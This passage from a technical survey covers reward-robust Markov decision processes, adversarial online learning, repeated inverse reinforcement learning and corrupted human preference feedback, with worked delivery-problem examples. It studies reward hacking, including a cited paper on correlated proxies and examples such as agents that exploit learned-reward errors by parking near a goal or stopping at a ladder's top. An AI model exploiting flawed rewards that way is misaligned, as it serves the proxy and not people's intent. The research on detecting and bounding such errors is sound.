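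The penalties greatly reduce computation. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, reports that evaluating a policy on a 5-by-5 grid took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds by solving for the worst case directly. Both methods gave the same values. But the convergence proof holds only for small transition errors. With 25 states, α_P must be below about 0.0105 for a discount factor of 0.95 and below about 0.002 for 0.99.

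They also work out which reward errors correspond to standard penalties. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which RLHF commonly penalises to keep the system near its starting model, corresponds to an adversary who lowers the reward of each action that the policy makes likelier than the reference does. The reduction is the penalty's weight times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so if training makes an answer 100 times likelier, the adversary lowers its reward by 4.6 times the weight. It is reasonable to worry that the learned reward is too high for answers that training has made likelier, but this set of errors depends on the policy, so nobody could have specified it beforehand as a description of labellers' mistakes.

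Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that no penalty on the policy can also cover transition errors exactly if it depends only on the policy and the modelled transitions. If every state gives the same reward, every policy has the same return in every environment, so the worst-case return equals the ordinary return and the penalty must be zero. Since the penalty does not depend on the reward, it must be zero in all other problems as well.

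Training against reward errors can still give some protection against changes in the environment. Ashlag and colleagues rewarded agents for spreading their visits over many states, which protects exactly against a certain set of reward errors and gives a lower bound on return under some transition errors. After training on an empty grid, these agents reached the goal much more often when large walls blocked parts of it than agents trained only to vary their actions, probably because they had learned several routes. Varying the actions worked slightly better when the obstacles were small and scattered. The experiments measured success rates on sampled obstacles, so they support the method but provide little evidence about the worst case.

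All these equivalences are about worst-case return, so someone who needs a regret bound can't use them directly.

### When the same mistake appears everywhere

The equivalences of Derman and colleagues also assume that errors are independent across states, a condition called rectangularity. This assumption allows a state-by-state calculation, as it does for the maximin value with uncertain transitions.

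Human errors often violate the condition. If labellers overrate a confident tone, they probably do so for both medical and legal questions. One unknown number, the size of the bias, then affects the reward in thousands of states. A set that lets the bias vary freely from state to state still contains the true reward function, so its bound remains valid, but it also contains many combinations of biases that could not occur.

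In the delivery problem, for example, the unknown value of a delivery, r, is the same whichever route the agent takes. If we instead let the adversary choose separate values for deliveries by the direct route and by the detour, each between 0.2 and 1, the minimax regret rises from 0.175 to 0.258. The best policy then takes the direct route with probability 0.139 and otherwise stays. In one of its two worst cases, a delivery is worth 0.2 by the direct route and 1 by the detour.

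Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that the usual state-by-state calculation makes this mistake. Given a set of linked errors, it returns the worst case over the smallest set that contains them and lets errors vary independently between states. Their alternative puts a single limit α on the distance between the whole true reward function and the whole learned one. Return is the inner product of reward and occupancy measure, so the worst-case return is the ordinary return minus α times the length of the occupancy measure. That length is 20 if a policy spends all 20 steps of an episode on one state-action pair, but 2 if it spreads them evenly over 100 pairs, which makes the penalty a tenth as large.

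Both approaches were tested on rewards with correlated random errors that neither approach had been given information about. Over 1,000 draws, the policy with the single limit did better in the worst 5% of cases, and its results depended less on the choice of α. This is encouraging, although a single limit on distance describes a common bias only crudely.

Another way to link the errors is through correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the true reward be any function that has a correlation c with the learned reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. Let m be the new policy's average learned reward, and let χ² be the average squared relative change in how often it visits each pair. Its true return per step then exceeds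 the reference policy's by at least

c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²).

The true reward is c times the learned reward plus a part uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls the uncorrelated part, and can do harm only through changes in behaviour that the learned reward does not account for. With c = 0.8 and m = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5 when χ² is 1.25. When χ² is 3, it is slightly negative, so the policy might be worse than the reference. There is no guarantee if the policy visits pairs that the reference never does. The result bounds improvement over the reference policy, so regret could still be large if that policy is poor.

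### Testing each delivery policy against the other adversary

By design, the direct route looks equally risky in both versions of the delivery problem. Its return lies between 0.18 and 0.9 whether the adversary sets the value of a delivery or the route's chance of success. But the two minimax-regret policies are very different, and neither does well against the adversary in the other version.

The policy built for the environment adversary takes the direct route with probability 0.139 and the detour otherwise, and makes a delivery with probability 0.814. If a delivery is worth only 0.2, the policy's return is 0.163. Staying would have returned 0.6, so the policy's regret is 0.437, about five times its guaranteed maximum of 0.086 against the environment adversary.

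The policy built for the reward adversary takes the direct route with probability 0.417 and stays otherwise. If the direct route's chance of success is only 0.18, the policy's return is 0.417 × 0.18 + 0.583 × 0.6 = 0.425. The detour would have returned 0.8, so the regret is 0.375, more than twice the guaranteed bound of 0.175.

An error in the reward for an outcome affects every route that can lead to it. When the value of a delivery falls from 1 to 0.2, the direct route loses 0.72, the detour loses 0.64, and only staying loses nothing. If a transition error instead lowers the direct route's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.18, that route again loses 0.72, so an analyst who looked only at the direct route could not tell the two errors apart. But a transition error affects only the route where it occurs, so the detour loses nothing and becomes the best option.

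| Policy | Worst-case regret, delivery value uncertain | Worst-case regret, direct route uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the reward adversary: direct 0.417, stay 0.583 | 0.175 | 0.375 |
| Built for the environment adversary: direct 0.139, detour 0.861 | 0.437 | 0.086 |
| Built for independent delivery values: direct 0.139, stay 0.861 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Built for either adversary: direct 0.139, detour 0.312, stay 0.549 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

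The third policy was built for the reward adversary who may value deliveries differently on each route, but its bound of 0.258 also covers the environment adversary. Making a delivery worth 0.2 by the direct route and 1 by the detour has the same effect on the three returns as making the direct route succeed with probability 0.18. In this problem, a reward bound therefore covers a transition error if the reward set contains an equivalent reward error. The rule is this simple only because the agent makes a single decision, so the equivalent reward is the same for every policy.

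Planning explicitly for both adversaries gives a lower worst-case regret. If the analyst knows that either the value of a delivery or the direct route may be wrong, but not both, the best policy mixes all three options and has a worst-case regret of 0.196. If both may be wrong at once, the minimax regret is 0.202. These figures are slightly above the 0.175 that the reward adversary alone can force, but more than twice the 0.086 that the environment adversary alone can force, so someone who trusts the reward has good reason not to guard against both.

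### Learning a fixed reward from changing tasks

So far the agent has had one chance to act and no way to learn the reward. If it faces many tasks in turn and a person corrects its mistakes, an adversary who keeps changing the environment may end up revealing the reward to the agent. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this case. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it.

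The person has a reward function θ* that assigns each state a number between −1 and 1. It stays the same across tasks, and the agent never sees it. Each task adds a known environment and its own known reward, R. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a space, while θ* covers what people expect of any good driver, such as not boxing in other cars. An adversary may choose every environment and every R.

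1. The agent sees the environment and R, and proposes a policy.
2. The person checks the policy's regret under θ* + R.
3. If the regret is at most ε, the next task begins. If it is larger, the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid in the space of reward functions that is certain to contain the true reward, θ*. In each task it acts as though the ellipsoid's centre were θ*. When it makes a mistake, the demonstrated policy is better than the agent's under θ*, but no better under the centre. This rules out every reward function on one side of a hyperplane through the centre, so the agent discards that half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

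Each cut multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown rewards. The volume can't shrink forever, because a cut never removes a reward function within ε/2 of θ*. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one gives

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε).

When returns are averaged per step, an agent with ten unknown rewards (d = 10) and ε = 0.1 makes at most 1,064 mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the limit to 1,571. The limit grows roughly with d², so it is large for a problem with thousands of states. But if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, d is only the number of features.

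No algorithm can avoid all mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary who asks about one unknown reward at a time, always setting R so that the right choice depends on whether that reward is above or below the middle of its remaining range. Any agent is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range. The adversary therefore forces a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε), but the answers also give the agent the information it lacked.

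A single task would not have revealed so much, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Suppose the detour in the delivery problem is closed. A person who values a delivery at r takes the direct route only if its chance of success times r exceeds 0.6. If they go when the chance is 0.9, r must be at least 0.67. If they stay when it is 0.75, r must be at most 0.8. Each chance of success tests a different threshold for r. These tasks cannot distinguish between values of r below 0.6, which all lead to staying whatever the chance of success. The agent needs to distinguish between them only if it is given a task in which staying has a lower reward.

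Behaviour over all possible tasks determines θ* up to a constant added to every state, which has no effect on regret. If the agent can choose the tasks itself, it needs only seven demonstrations to find every reward to within 0.01. It sets up a world in which each state offers two options, staying there or moving to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. One demonstration then shows, for each state, whether θ* + R is above or below zero, so the agent can adjust R to run a binary search on all the states in parallel.

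Learning is harder if the environment is fixed and only R changes. For instance, if two states occur equally often whatever the agent does, no demonstration can show how the reward is divided between them. With a fixed environment, the accuracy that Amin and colleagues guarantee depends on how much the available policies differ in the states they visit.

The mistake bound, like a bound on cumulative regret, can't be used to predict which tasks will go badly. An agent that has made no mistakes in 1,000 tasks may still do badly on the next if it depends on a part of θ* that no earlier task tested.

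The bound also depends heavily on the person. Amin and colleagues relax the requirement for a complete optimal policy by letting the person demonstrate single runs, starting from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The agent needs to combine several runs before each cut, and the mistake bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε². But the person must still notice every serious mistake. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person fails to see that it is suboptimal. That is hard to accept for feedback on AI systems, where a persuasive wrong answer may cause regret because nobody notices it.

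## Bounding regret when rewards or transitions change every episode

An adversary may also choose a new reward function or a new environment before every episode, while the learner revises its policy after each one. The learner acts before it knows the adversary's choice, so it can't guarantee low regret in any particular episode. It aims for low cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall in reward over T episodes against the best single policy in hindsight. If this total grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode falls towards zero.

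Learners can achieve sublinear regret when only the rewards change between episodes, even if they don't know the transition probabilities. When the transitions also change, they may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

### Changing rewards as a linear problem

Most of this literature replaces rewards with losses between 0 and 1, where a loss is 1 minus the reward, so regret stays the same. The adversary fixes a loss function ℓₜ for every episode t in advance, while the transition probabilities never change. After each episode, the learner observes only the states it visited and the losses it incurred there.

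A policy's expected loss is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state involves products of many earlier action probabilities. But the loss, like expected return, is linear in the occupancy measure d. The set of permitted occupancy measures depends only on the environment, so it is the same convex set in every episode. The learner repeatedly picks a point in this set, and its loss is the inner product of that point with a vector chosen by the adversary. This is online linear optimization, for which researchers had good methods long before they applied them to MDPs.

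A fixed policy's total loss is the inner product of its occupancy measure with the sum of the loss functions, so the comparison policy, the best fixed policy in hindsight, is optimal for the average loss function. In the delivery problem, suppose the value of a delivery alternates between 1 and 0.2, averaging 0.6. The direct route then returns 0.54 on average and staying returns 0.6, so the best fixed policy is to stay, although the direct route is better by 0.3 in half of the episodes.

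### One update of the policy

An adversary can easily exploit the obvious strategy of using whichever policy has the lowest total loss so far. Suppose there are two actions, with losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first episode. After that, the adversary alternates, giving a loss of 1 to the second action, then to the first, and a loss of 0 to the other action each time. The action with the lower total always receives the next loss of 1, so the learner loses 1 in every episode after the first, while either fixed action loses about half as much.

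Mirror descent avoids these jumps by penalising large changes. The next occupancy measure is the permitted d that minimises

η · Σ d(s, a) · ℓ̂ₜ(s, a) + D(d, dₜ),

where ℓ̂ₜ is an estimate of the losses in the episode just played, dₜ is the current occupancy measure, and D is a measure of distance, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learning rate η sets how strongly one episode affects the policy.

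In a one-step problem, the solution is to multiply each action's probability by exp(−η × estimated loss) and rescale. With η = 0.1, two equally likely actions and estimated losses of 2 and 0, the first action's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.409, and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. In longer episodes, the new measure must also keep visits into each state equal to visits out of it, so a high loss in a late state also makes the earlier actions that lead there less likely. The learner then computes its next policy from the new measure.

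Li and Tsuchiya use a closely related update, follow-the-regularized-leader, which minimises the sum of all estimated losses so far plus a penalty Ψ(d)/η. The penalty is larger when the occupancy measure d concentrates on few pairs. This keeps the learner from committing fully to the current leader, which caused the failure in the example with alternating losses.

A small η makes the learner slow to abandon bad actions, and a large one makes it overreact to single episodes. In a one-step problem with A actions, where the learner sees every action's loss after each episode, regret over T episodes is at most ln(A)/η + ηT/2. Choosing η to minimize this bound gives √(2T ln A). With four actions and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 167, or 0.017 per episode.

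### Estimating the losses the learner did not see

The update needs a loss for every state-action pair, but the learner observes losses only for the pairs it visited. The usual estimate for a visited pair is the observed loss divided by the probability of visiting that pair, and the estimate for all other pairs is zero. If the learner visits a pair in 10% of episodes and the loss there is 0.6, the estimate is 6 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, so it averages to the true loss of 0.6.

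The probability of a visit depends on the transitions, which the learner doesn't know. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) describes how an algorithm from 2020 deals with this. The algorithm keeps a set of transition probabilities consistent with the visits so far, and divides each observed loss by the highest visit probability the set allows. If the true probability is 0.1 and the highest plausible one is 0.2, a loss of 0.6 is estimated as 0.3 on average. This underestimate shrinks as data accumulate, but until then it makes poorly understood state-action pairs look better than they are, so the learner keeps trying them.

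The 2020 algorithm has regret Õ(HS√(AT)), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound was H√(SAT), a factor of √S smaller. For a problem with 100 states, the gap was a factor of 10 in regret, or 100 in the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret.

Li and Tsuchiya closed the gap with an algorithm whose regret is Õ(H√(SAT)). Part of the extra factor came from dividing by the highest plausible probability. Their algorithm avoids this division by adding each observed loss to the update gradually, over many later episodes. In a simplified version, the learner counts an observed loss again in every episode until it next visits the same pair under the same policy. If the chance of that visit is 0.1 per episode, the wait averages ten episodes, so a loss of 0.6 contributes 6 on average. This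 gives the same result as dividing by 0.1, without requiring the probability. The actual algorithm gives each loss a weight and reduces that weight after every episode, using an estimate of the visit probability from the path the learner has just followed.

The rest of the extra factor came from planning with imperfect transition estimates. Earlier proofs allowed for the worst error consistent with the data. Li and Tsuchiya instead estimate the effect of these errors by comparing the predicted value of the next state with the value of the state the learner reached. They then add this estimate to the losses so that the update accounts for it.

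### The combination lock

If the transitions also change, so does the set of permitted occupancy measures, and the same policy may reach a state often in one episode and never in the next. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a construction based on a combination lock to prove how much this can increase regret.

Each episode has H steps, and at each step the learner chooses action 0 or 1. The learner starts in a good state labelled 0. Every later step has one good state and one bad state, but the learner sees only their labels, which are also 0 and 1.

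- The combination is a secret string of H bits, which stays the same in every episode.
- Before each episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each step to decide which label the good state gets.
- In a good state labelled 0, the right action is that step's bit of the combination. In a good state labelled 1, it is the opposite bit.
- The right action leads to the next good state and the wrong action to the next bad state. From a bad state, both actions lead to the next bad state.
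- The only reward comes at the end. It is 1 with probability 1/2 if the learner has made no mistakes, and with probability 1/2 − ε otherwise.

A single fixed policy opens the lock in every episode by playing the bit in states labelled 0 and its opposite in states labelled 1. The states the learner passes through don't help it find this policy. The next label is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the learner does, so it can't tell whether it has already made a mistake.

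Each episode tests exactly one combination. If the learner sees the labels 0, 1, 0 and plays 1, 1, 1, it has tested the combination 1, 0, 1. A failed test doesn't show how many bits were right. The problem is therefore as hard as choosing among 2ᴴ slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often than the rest.

The lower bound follows from counting tests. Let N = 2ᴴ. In T episodes the learner tests each combination T/N times on average, so at least half of the combinations get no more than 2T/N tests. Telling a success rate of 1/2 from one of 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² tests. If the adversary sets ε to a suitable fraction of √(N/T), the learner probably can't identify the right combination when it is in this less-tested half. The learner then loses ε in most episodes, so its regret is of order εT, which is of order √(NT).

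When T is smaller than N, this value of ε would exceed 1, so Tian and colleagues cap it at 1/4. The learner then loses a constant amount in most episodes. Its regret is therefore at least of order

min{√(2ᴴ · T), T}.

The bound also holds if the adversary fixes the whole sequence of environments in advance, since some sequence must be at least as bad for the learner as the average over the coin tosses. Remembering earlier states and actions within the episode does not help the learner.

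No such lock is possible when only the rewards change. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) shows that learning with fixed transitions and adversarial rewards takes about as much data as learning in an MDP that never changes, provided the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that any average of possible reward functions is also possible. An adversary who draws reward functions at random then gives the learner an ordinary MDP on average. Averaging environments doesn't generally produce an ordinary environment. For example, the lock's labels are completely random when averaged over the coin tosses, yet its final reward depends on every action in the episode.

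After proving their result, Tian and colleagues weaken the benchmark. They treat the changing environment as an opponent in a game and compare the learner's return with the return it could guarantee against the worst opponent. Regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring other factors. But in the lock, the worst opponent sends the learner to the bad states whatever the learner does, so a learner that never finds the combination has no regret on this benchmark.

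### Too little data or too much computation

An older result, published by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues in 2013, shows that keeping regret low under changing transitions is computationally hard even if the learner sees every loss and every transition probability after each episode. This differs from the lock, which prevents even learners with unlimited computing power from keeping regret low, because they never receive the data they need.

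*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) separates the problem of having enough data from that of having enough computation. If the learner sees the full loss and transition functions after each episode, it can track the past losses of every deterministic policy and favour those with lower totals. Its regret is then of order H√(ST ln A), which the paper proves is the best possible. The learner therefore has enough data, but scoring every policy is impractical because 100 states and four actions give 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

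They also find that the learner needs an exponential amount of data only when it can't see the transition function after each episode. Seeing losses only on its own path does not cause this by itself. In the lock, the full transition table from one episode would reveal the combination, because the two actions lead to different states only from a good state.

Schlisselberg and colleagues use a larger lock, with A actions and n states per step, to raise the lower bound to √(Aᴴ · n · T). They also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic and similar factors.

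### How many episodes each rate requires

In an example with 20-step episodes, 100 states (five per step) and four actions, the goal is an average regret of 5% of the largest possible return. With rewards of up to 1 at every step, the target is a regret of 1 per episode. Setting H√(SAT)/T equal to 1 gives T = H²SA = 160,000. The lock's return is at most 1 per episode, so the target there is 0.05, and T must be at least 2²⁰/0.05², about 420 million.

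| What changes | What the learner sees afterwards | Regret | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | its own path (2020 algorithm) | HS√(AT) | 16 million |
| Losses | its own path (Li and Tsuchiya) | H√(SAT) | 160,000 |
| Losses and transitions | everything | H√(ST ln A) | 55,000 |
| Losses and transitions | its own path (lock with two actions) | at least √(2ᴴT) | at least 420 million |

The figures ignore constants and logarithms. The lock in the last row has only about 40 states, and the version with four actions and five states per step requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes. Adding ten steps multiplies the requirement for the two-action lock by 1,024 but multiplies H²SA by only 2.25 if the number of states stays the same.

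The figure of 160,000 also omits a part of Li and Tsuchiya's bound that does not grow with T. For this problem, that part is about 2.6 × 10¹², even before constants and logarithms. Since total regret can't exceed 20 per episode, their guarantee is vacuous for the first 130 billion episodes. Their result settles how regret grows in the long run, but the older rate is more useful to someone who needs a number for a problem of this size. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a bound for fixed transitions that grows at the 2020 rate, and the corresponding part is only about 800,000, which is small compared with the 16 million episodes already needed at that rate.

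### Environments that change only a little

The lock's transitions change at every step of every episode. Real environments are usually more stable, and there are two ways to use that stability to prove a better bound.

One way to bound regret is to limit the total change in the transitions. Jin and colleagues compare each episode's transitions with a single fixed set of transition probabilities. At each step of the episode, they find the state-action pair with the largest difference, measured as the sum of absolute differences in next-state probabilities. They add these largest differences over all steps and episodes. The transition corruption C is the smallest total that any fixed set gives. Their algorithm has regret of order √T + C, omitting other factors.

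Suppose there are a million episodes, so √T is 1,000. If the adversary completely changes the transitions at one step in each of 500 episodes, C is at most 1,000, because the difference at one step can't exceed 2. The regret bound then keeps the same order of magnitude. If the adversary changes that step in every episode, C may be around a million, and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret falls.

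To obtain this result, Jin and colleagues widen the range of plausible transition probabilities. Corruption of C can shift an observed frequency by order C/m after m visits, so they add a margin of that size. They also reduce the estimated losses in states the learner seldom reaches, since corrupted transitions could make those states look worse than they are. A further procedure removes the need to know C beforehand.

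The other way is to limit where the changes happen. Schlisselberg and colleagues allow the adversary to change the transitions arbitrarily, but only at k fixed steps of the episode. They give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. A bound based on total corruption is useless if an attacker controls that router in every episode, however reliable the rest of the network is.

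Their method separates the part of an occupancy measure that changes between episodes from the part that doesn't. Suppose a policy sends a message to the router with probability 0.8, the attacker forwards it to server B with probability 0.5 in this episode, and reliable links carry it from B to its destination with probability 0.9. The message arrives by this path with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. For this policy, the reliable steps contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in every episode, and the attacker contributes 0.5 in this one. The learner optimizes over the stable part and treats the attacker's part as a factor in the changing loss, so the problem is again linear over a fixed set.

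However, the learner has to distinguish every possible outcome of the k adversarial steps, and the number of outcomes grows exponentially with k. If those steps are consecutive and there are n states per step, the main part of the regret bound is H√(n³ · Aᵏ⁺¹ · T). In the problem with 20 steps, five states per step and four actions, one adversarial step requires about 800,000 episodes by this measure, and each further adversarial step multiplies that by four. Learning the reliable transitions already takes about 16 million episodes, so the first few adversarial steps add fairly little.

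This version is computationally inefficient and assumes that the learner knows which steps are vulnerable. If the learner doesn't know, it can run a separate copy of the algorithm for every possible set of vulnerable steps, which means 190 copies if two of 20 steps are vulnerable. The extra regret then grows as T^(2/3), but Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this is the best possible rate.

### An opponent who reacts to past policies

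All these comparisons measure how another policy would have done against the same choices by the adversary. This makes little sense if the adversary reacts to the learner. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, mention a government that sets tax rates while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving away. If the government had used a different rate from the start, different people would live there now.

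Policy regret, in the technical sense, accounts for these reactions. Let fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ) be the opponent's behaviour in episode t after the learner has used policies π₁ to πₜ. Ordinary regret evaluates an alternative policy π against the behaviour that occurred, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ), whereas policy regret evaluates it against fₜ(π, …, π), the behaviour that would have occurred if the learner had used π from the first episode.

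Nguyen-Tang and Arora use an opponent who remembers only the learner's first policy to show how much the two can differ. Suppose the learner has two policies, A and B, and chooses A first with probability at least one half. If it starts with A, the opponent makes every policy return 0 in every episode. If it starts with B, the opponent makes B return 1 in every episode.

A learner that starts with A has an ordinary regret of zero, because no policy could have earned anything against the opponent it faced. But if it had used B from the beginning, it would have earned T. Its policy regret is therefore T, and nothing it does after the first episode can reduce that. The expected policy regret is at least T/2, since the learner starts with A at least half the time.

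Even when the opponent's memory is limited, the learner may have to try every policy. Suppose the opponent reacts only to the current policy, always in the same way, and rewards exactly one policy. With five states per step, 20 steps and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies to try. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a consistency condition. If two policies choose the same action in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The learner then has only 400 responses to learn, one for each combination of step, state and action, and its policy regret grows as √T.

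The consistency condition is plausible for an opponent pursuing their own interests, who gains nothing from reacting arbitrarily. It is less convincing for people who judge a system by its overall reputation, since one bad experience may change how they respond everywhere. If the opponent also remembers several past policies, the learner must change policy rarely, because after each change it has to wait for the opponent to forget the old policy.

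### Losses the learner can trust and losses it can't

The bounds for changing losses allow the reward to change in any way, which seems useful for human feedback. However, they assume that the learner observes the true loss of the actions it has just taken, while a system trained on a learned reward observes only the learned reward's estimate of that loss.

Suppose the learner trains for T episodes on a learned reward r̂ that is wrong by at most ε at every state-action pair, and its cumulative regret under r̂ is R. The argument that gave the bound of 2Hε for a single policy applies to each episode. Adding up over the episodes gives

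cumulative regret under the true reward ≤ R + 2HεT.

An online algorithm can make R/T arbitrarily small, but it does not affect the second term. With ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, the bound stays above 2 per episode however long training continues.

In the delivery problem, suppose the learned reward for a delivery is always 1, but its true value is 0.5. The learner soon settles on the direct route, and its regret under the learned reward is close to zero. But the direct route is truly worth 0.45 and staying is worth 0.6, so the learner loses 0.15 in every episode, or 150 over 1,000 episodes. If it could observe the true value after each delivery, it would soon stop travelling.

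Jin and colleagues point out a similar distinction in earlier work on corrupted losses. Their bound has no term for changes in the losses, because they measure regret under the losses the adversary sets. If there is one true loss function and the adversary only distorts what the learner observes, regret under the true function must also grow with the total distortion. Errors in a learned reward belong to this second case when people's real preferences stay the same.

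People could supply the true losses directly, but even the optimistic figure of 160,000 episodes would require 3.2 million correct judgements, one for each of the 20 steps in every episode.

### Learning from corrupted comparisons

In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) study a learner that repeatedly asks a person for comparisons, some of which are distorted. In each round t, the learner shows two actions, a and a′, and the person picks a with probability σ(μ(a) − μ(a′) + cₜ). Here μ is the person's true utility, σ is a function such as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, and cₜ is the person's error in perceiving the utility difference in that round. The total corruption C is the sum of the errors' absolute values. Regret measures how much more often the person would truly prefer the best action to the ones shown.

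They prove that regret is at least of order

d · max{√T, C},

where d is now the number of dimensions of the action space. There are no states or transitions in this model, so the difficulty comes entirely from the feedback.

A simple case shows why regret depends on the corruption budget C. Suppose one person prefers the first of two actions by a small amount g, and another prefers the second by g. An error of size g in each round can make both people appear indifferent, and the budget allows C/g such rounds. In those rounds, each comparison is equally likely to favor either action, so the learner can't tell which person it faces. For at least one of them, it shows the worse action at least half of the time and loses an amount proportional to g per round, so its total loss over C/g rounds is proportional to C.

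The bound holds even if the learner knows C and the person's errors fade with experience. Suppose the error in round t is at most t^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 by the millionth round. The total corruption over a million rounds can still be of order 32,000, while √T is only 1,000. Average regret still falls, but much more slowly than with accurate feedback. If the error shrinks as fast as 1/√t, total corruption is of order √T and doesn't change the growth rate of regret.

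A persistent bias is worse. If the error is 0.05 in every round, C is 0.05T, so the lower bound on average regret does not fall as T grows. More comparisons from the same person then make the learner more certain but not more accurate.

When the amount of corruption, C, is unknown, Cheng and colleagues find that the learner has to accept higher regret without corruption to be more robust to it. One of their algorithms has regret of order T^(1−α) + T^α · C over T rounds, apart from a factor that depends on d. The developer must choose α, which can be at most 1/4, without knowing C. With a million rounds and no corruption, this expression is about 32,000 for α = 0.25 and 251,000 for α = 0.1. If C is 20,000, it is about 664,000 for α = 0.25 and 331,000 for α = 0.1.

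This learner at least receives new comparisons every round, so it benefits if people's judgement improves. A reward model that developers fit once and freeze keeps the errors in its original data, including any that the same people would no longer make.

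## Deciding which worst case fits the errors of human feedback

A regret bound helps a developer only if its uncertainty set contains the errors that human feedback produces. Some errors make the learned reward wrong, some make the environment differ from the one used in training, and some come only from too little data. It also matters whether an error stays the same during training and whether one mistake affects many situations.

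| Error | What it changes | Fixed or moving | Shared across situations | Adversary that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | only the data | shrinks with more data | mostly not | reward, within statistical limits |
| Wrong model of how people compare | learned reward | fixed | yes | reward |
| Judges see only part of the outcome | learned reward | grows as training exploits it | yes, wherever the same thing is hidden | reward |
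| Judges disagree | whose reward counts | moves with the mix of people | within each group | reward, or both if the users change |
| Means confused with ends | learned reward | fixed | yes | reward, or both if the environment changes |
| Extrapolation beyond the data | learned reward | fixed, but the policy moves into it | along a feature such as length | reward |
| New prompts, users or tools | environment | moving | depends on the change | environment, or both if the labels don't cover it |

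### Where the errors come from

With too few comparisons, the learned reward is uncertain even if every judgement is right. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on this error in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The bound falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The proof assumes that the comparisons are informative and that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. If it can't, some error will remain however much data is collected.

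Developers may also misunderstand what people are comparing. They usually show people two short segments of behaviour and assume that people prefer the one with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward at every step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step segment it heads straight for the goal, and in another it walks away from it. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts indifference, but most people would prefer the first.

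If people compare in this way, the fitted function estimates the advantage of each action, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because no policy can collect more than zero and a policy gets zero only by taking the best action everywhere. Small errors in the estimate can change which policies are optimal. If some loop of actions has a slightly positive total, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent hurries to finish even when it should carry on.

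Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated preferences. They compared agents that used the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the action it rated highest. Performance differed in only 75 runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction. The mistake does no harm in a language model that treats each answer as a complete episode, because there are no loops to exploit, but it matters for agents that decide when to stop.

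Looking ahead does more damage if people reward promising positions for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an environment with three states. The first gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it may stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start.

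Suppose M is 20, ε is 0.01, and the learned reward is right except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because people liked to see the agent get close to the goal. An agent that keeps returning to the goal averages a learned reward of about 0.21 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state averages 1. Training therefore produces an agent that stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible, while the best policy averages 0.19.

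More comparisons would not correct this. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a segment by its reward plus the value of the position where it ends. They prove that if developers fit the usual model to unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on human comparisons stopped at the top of the ladder.

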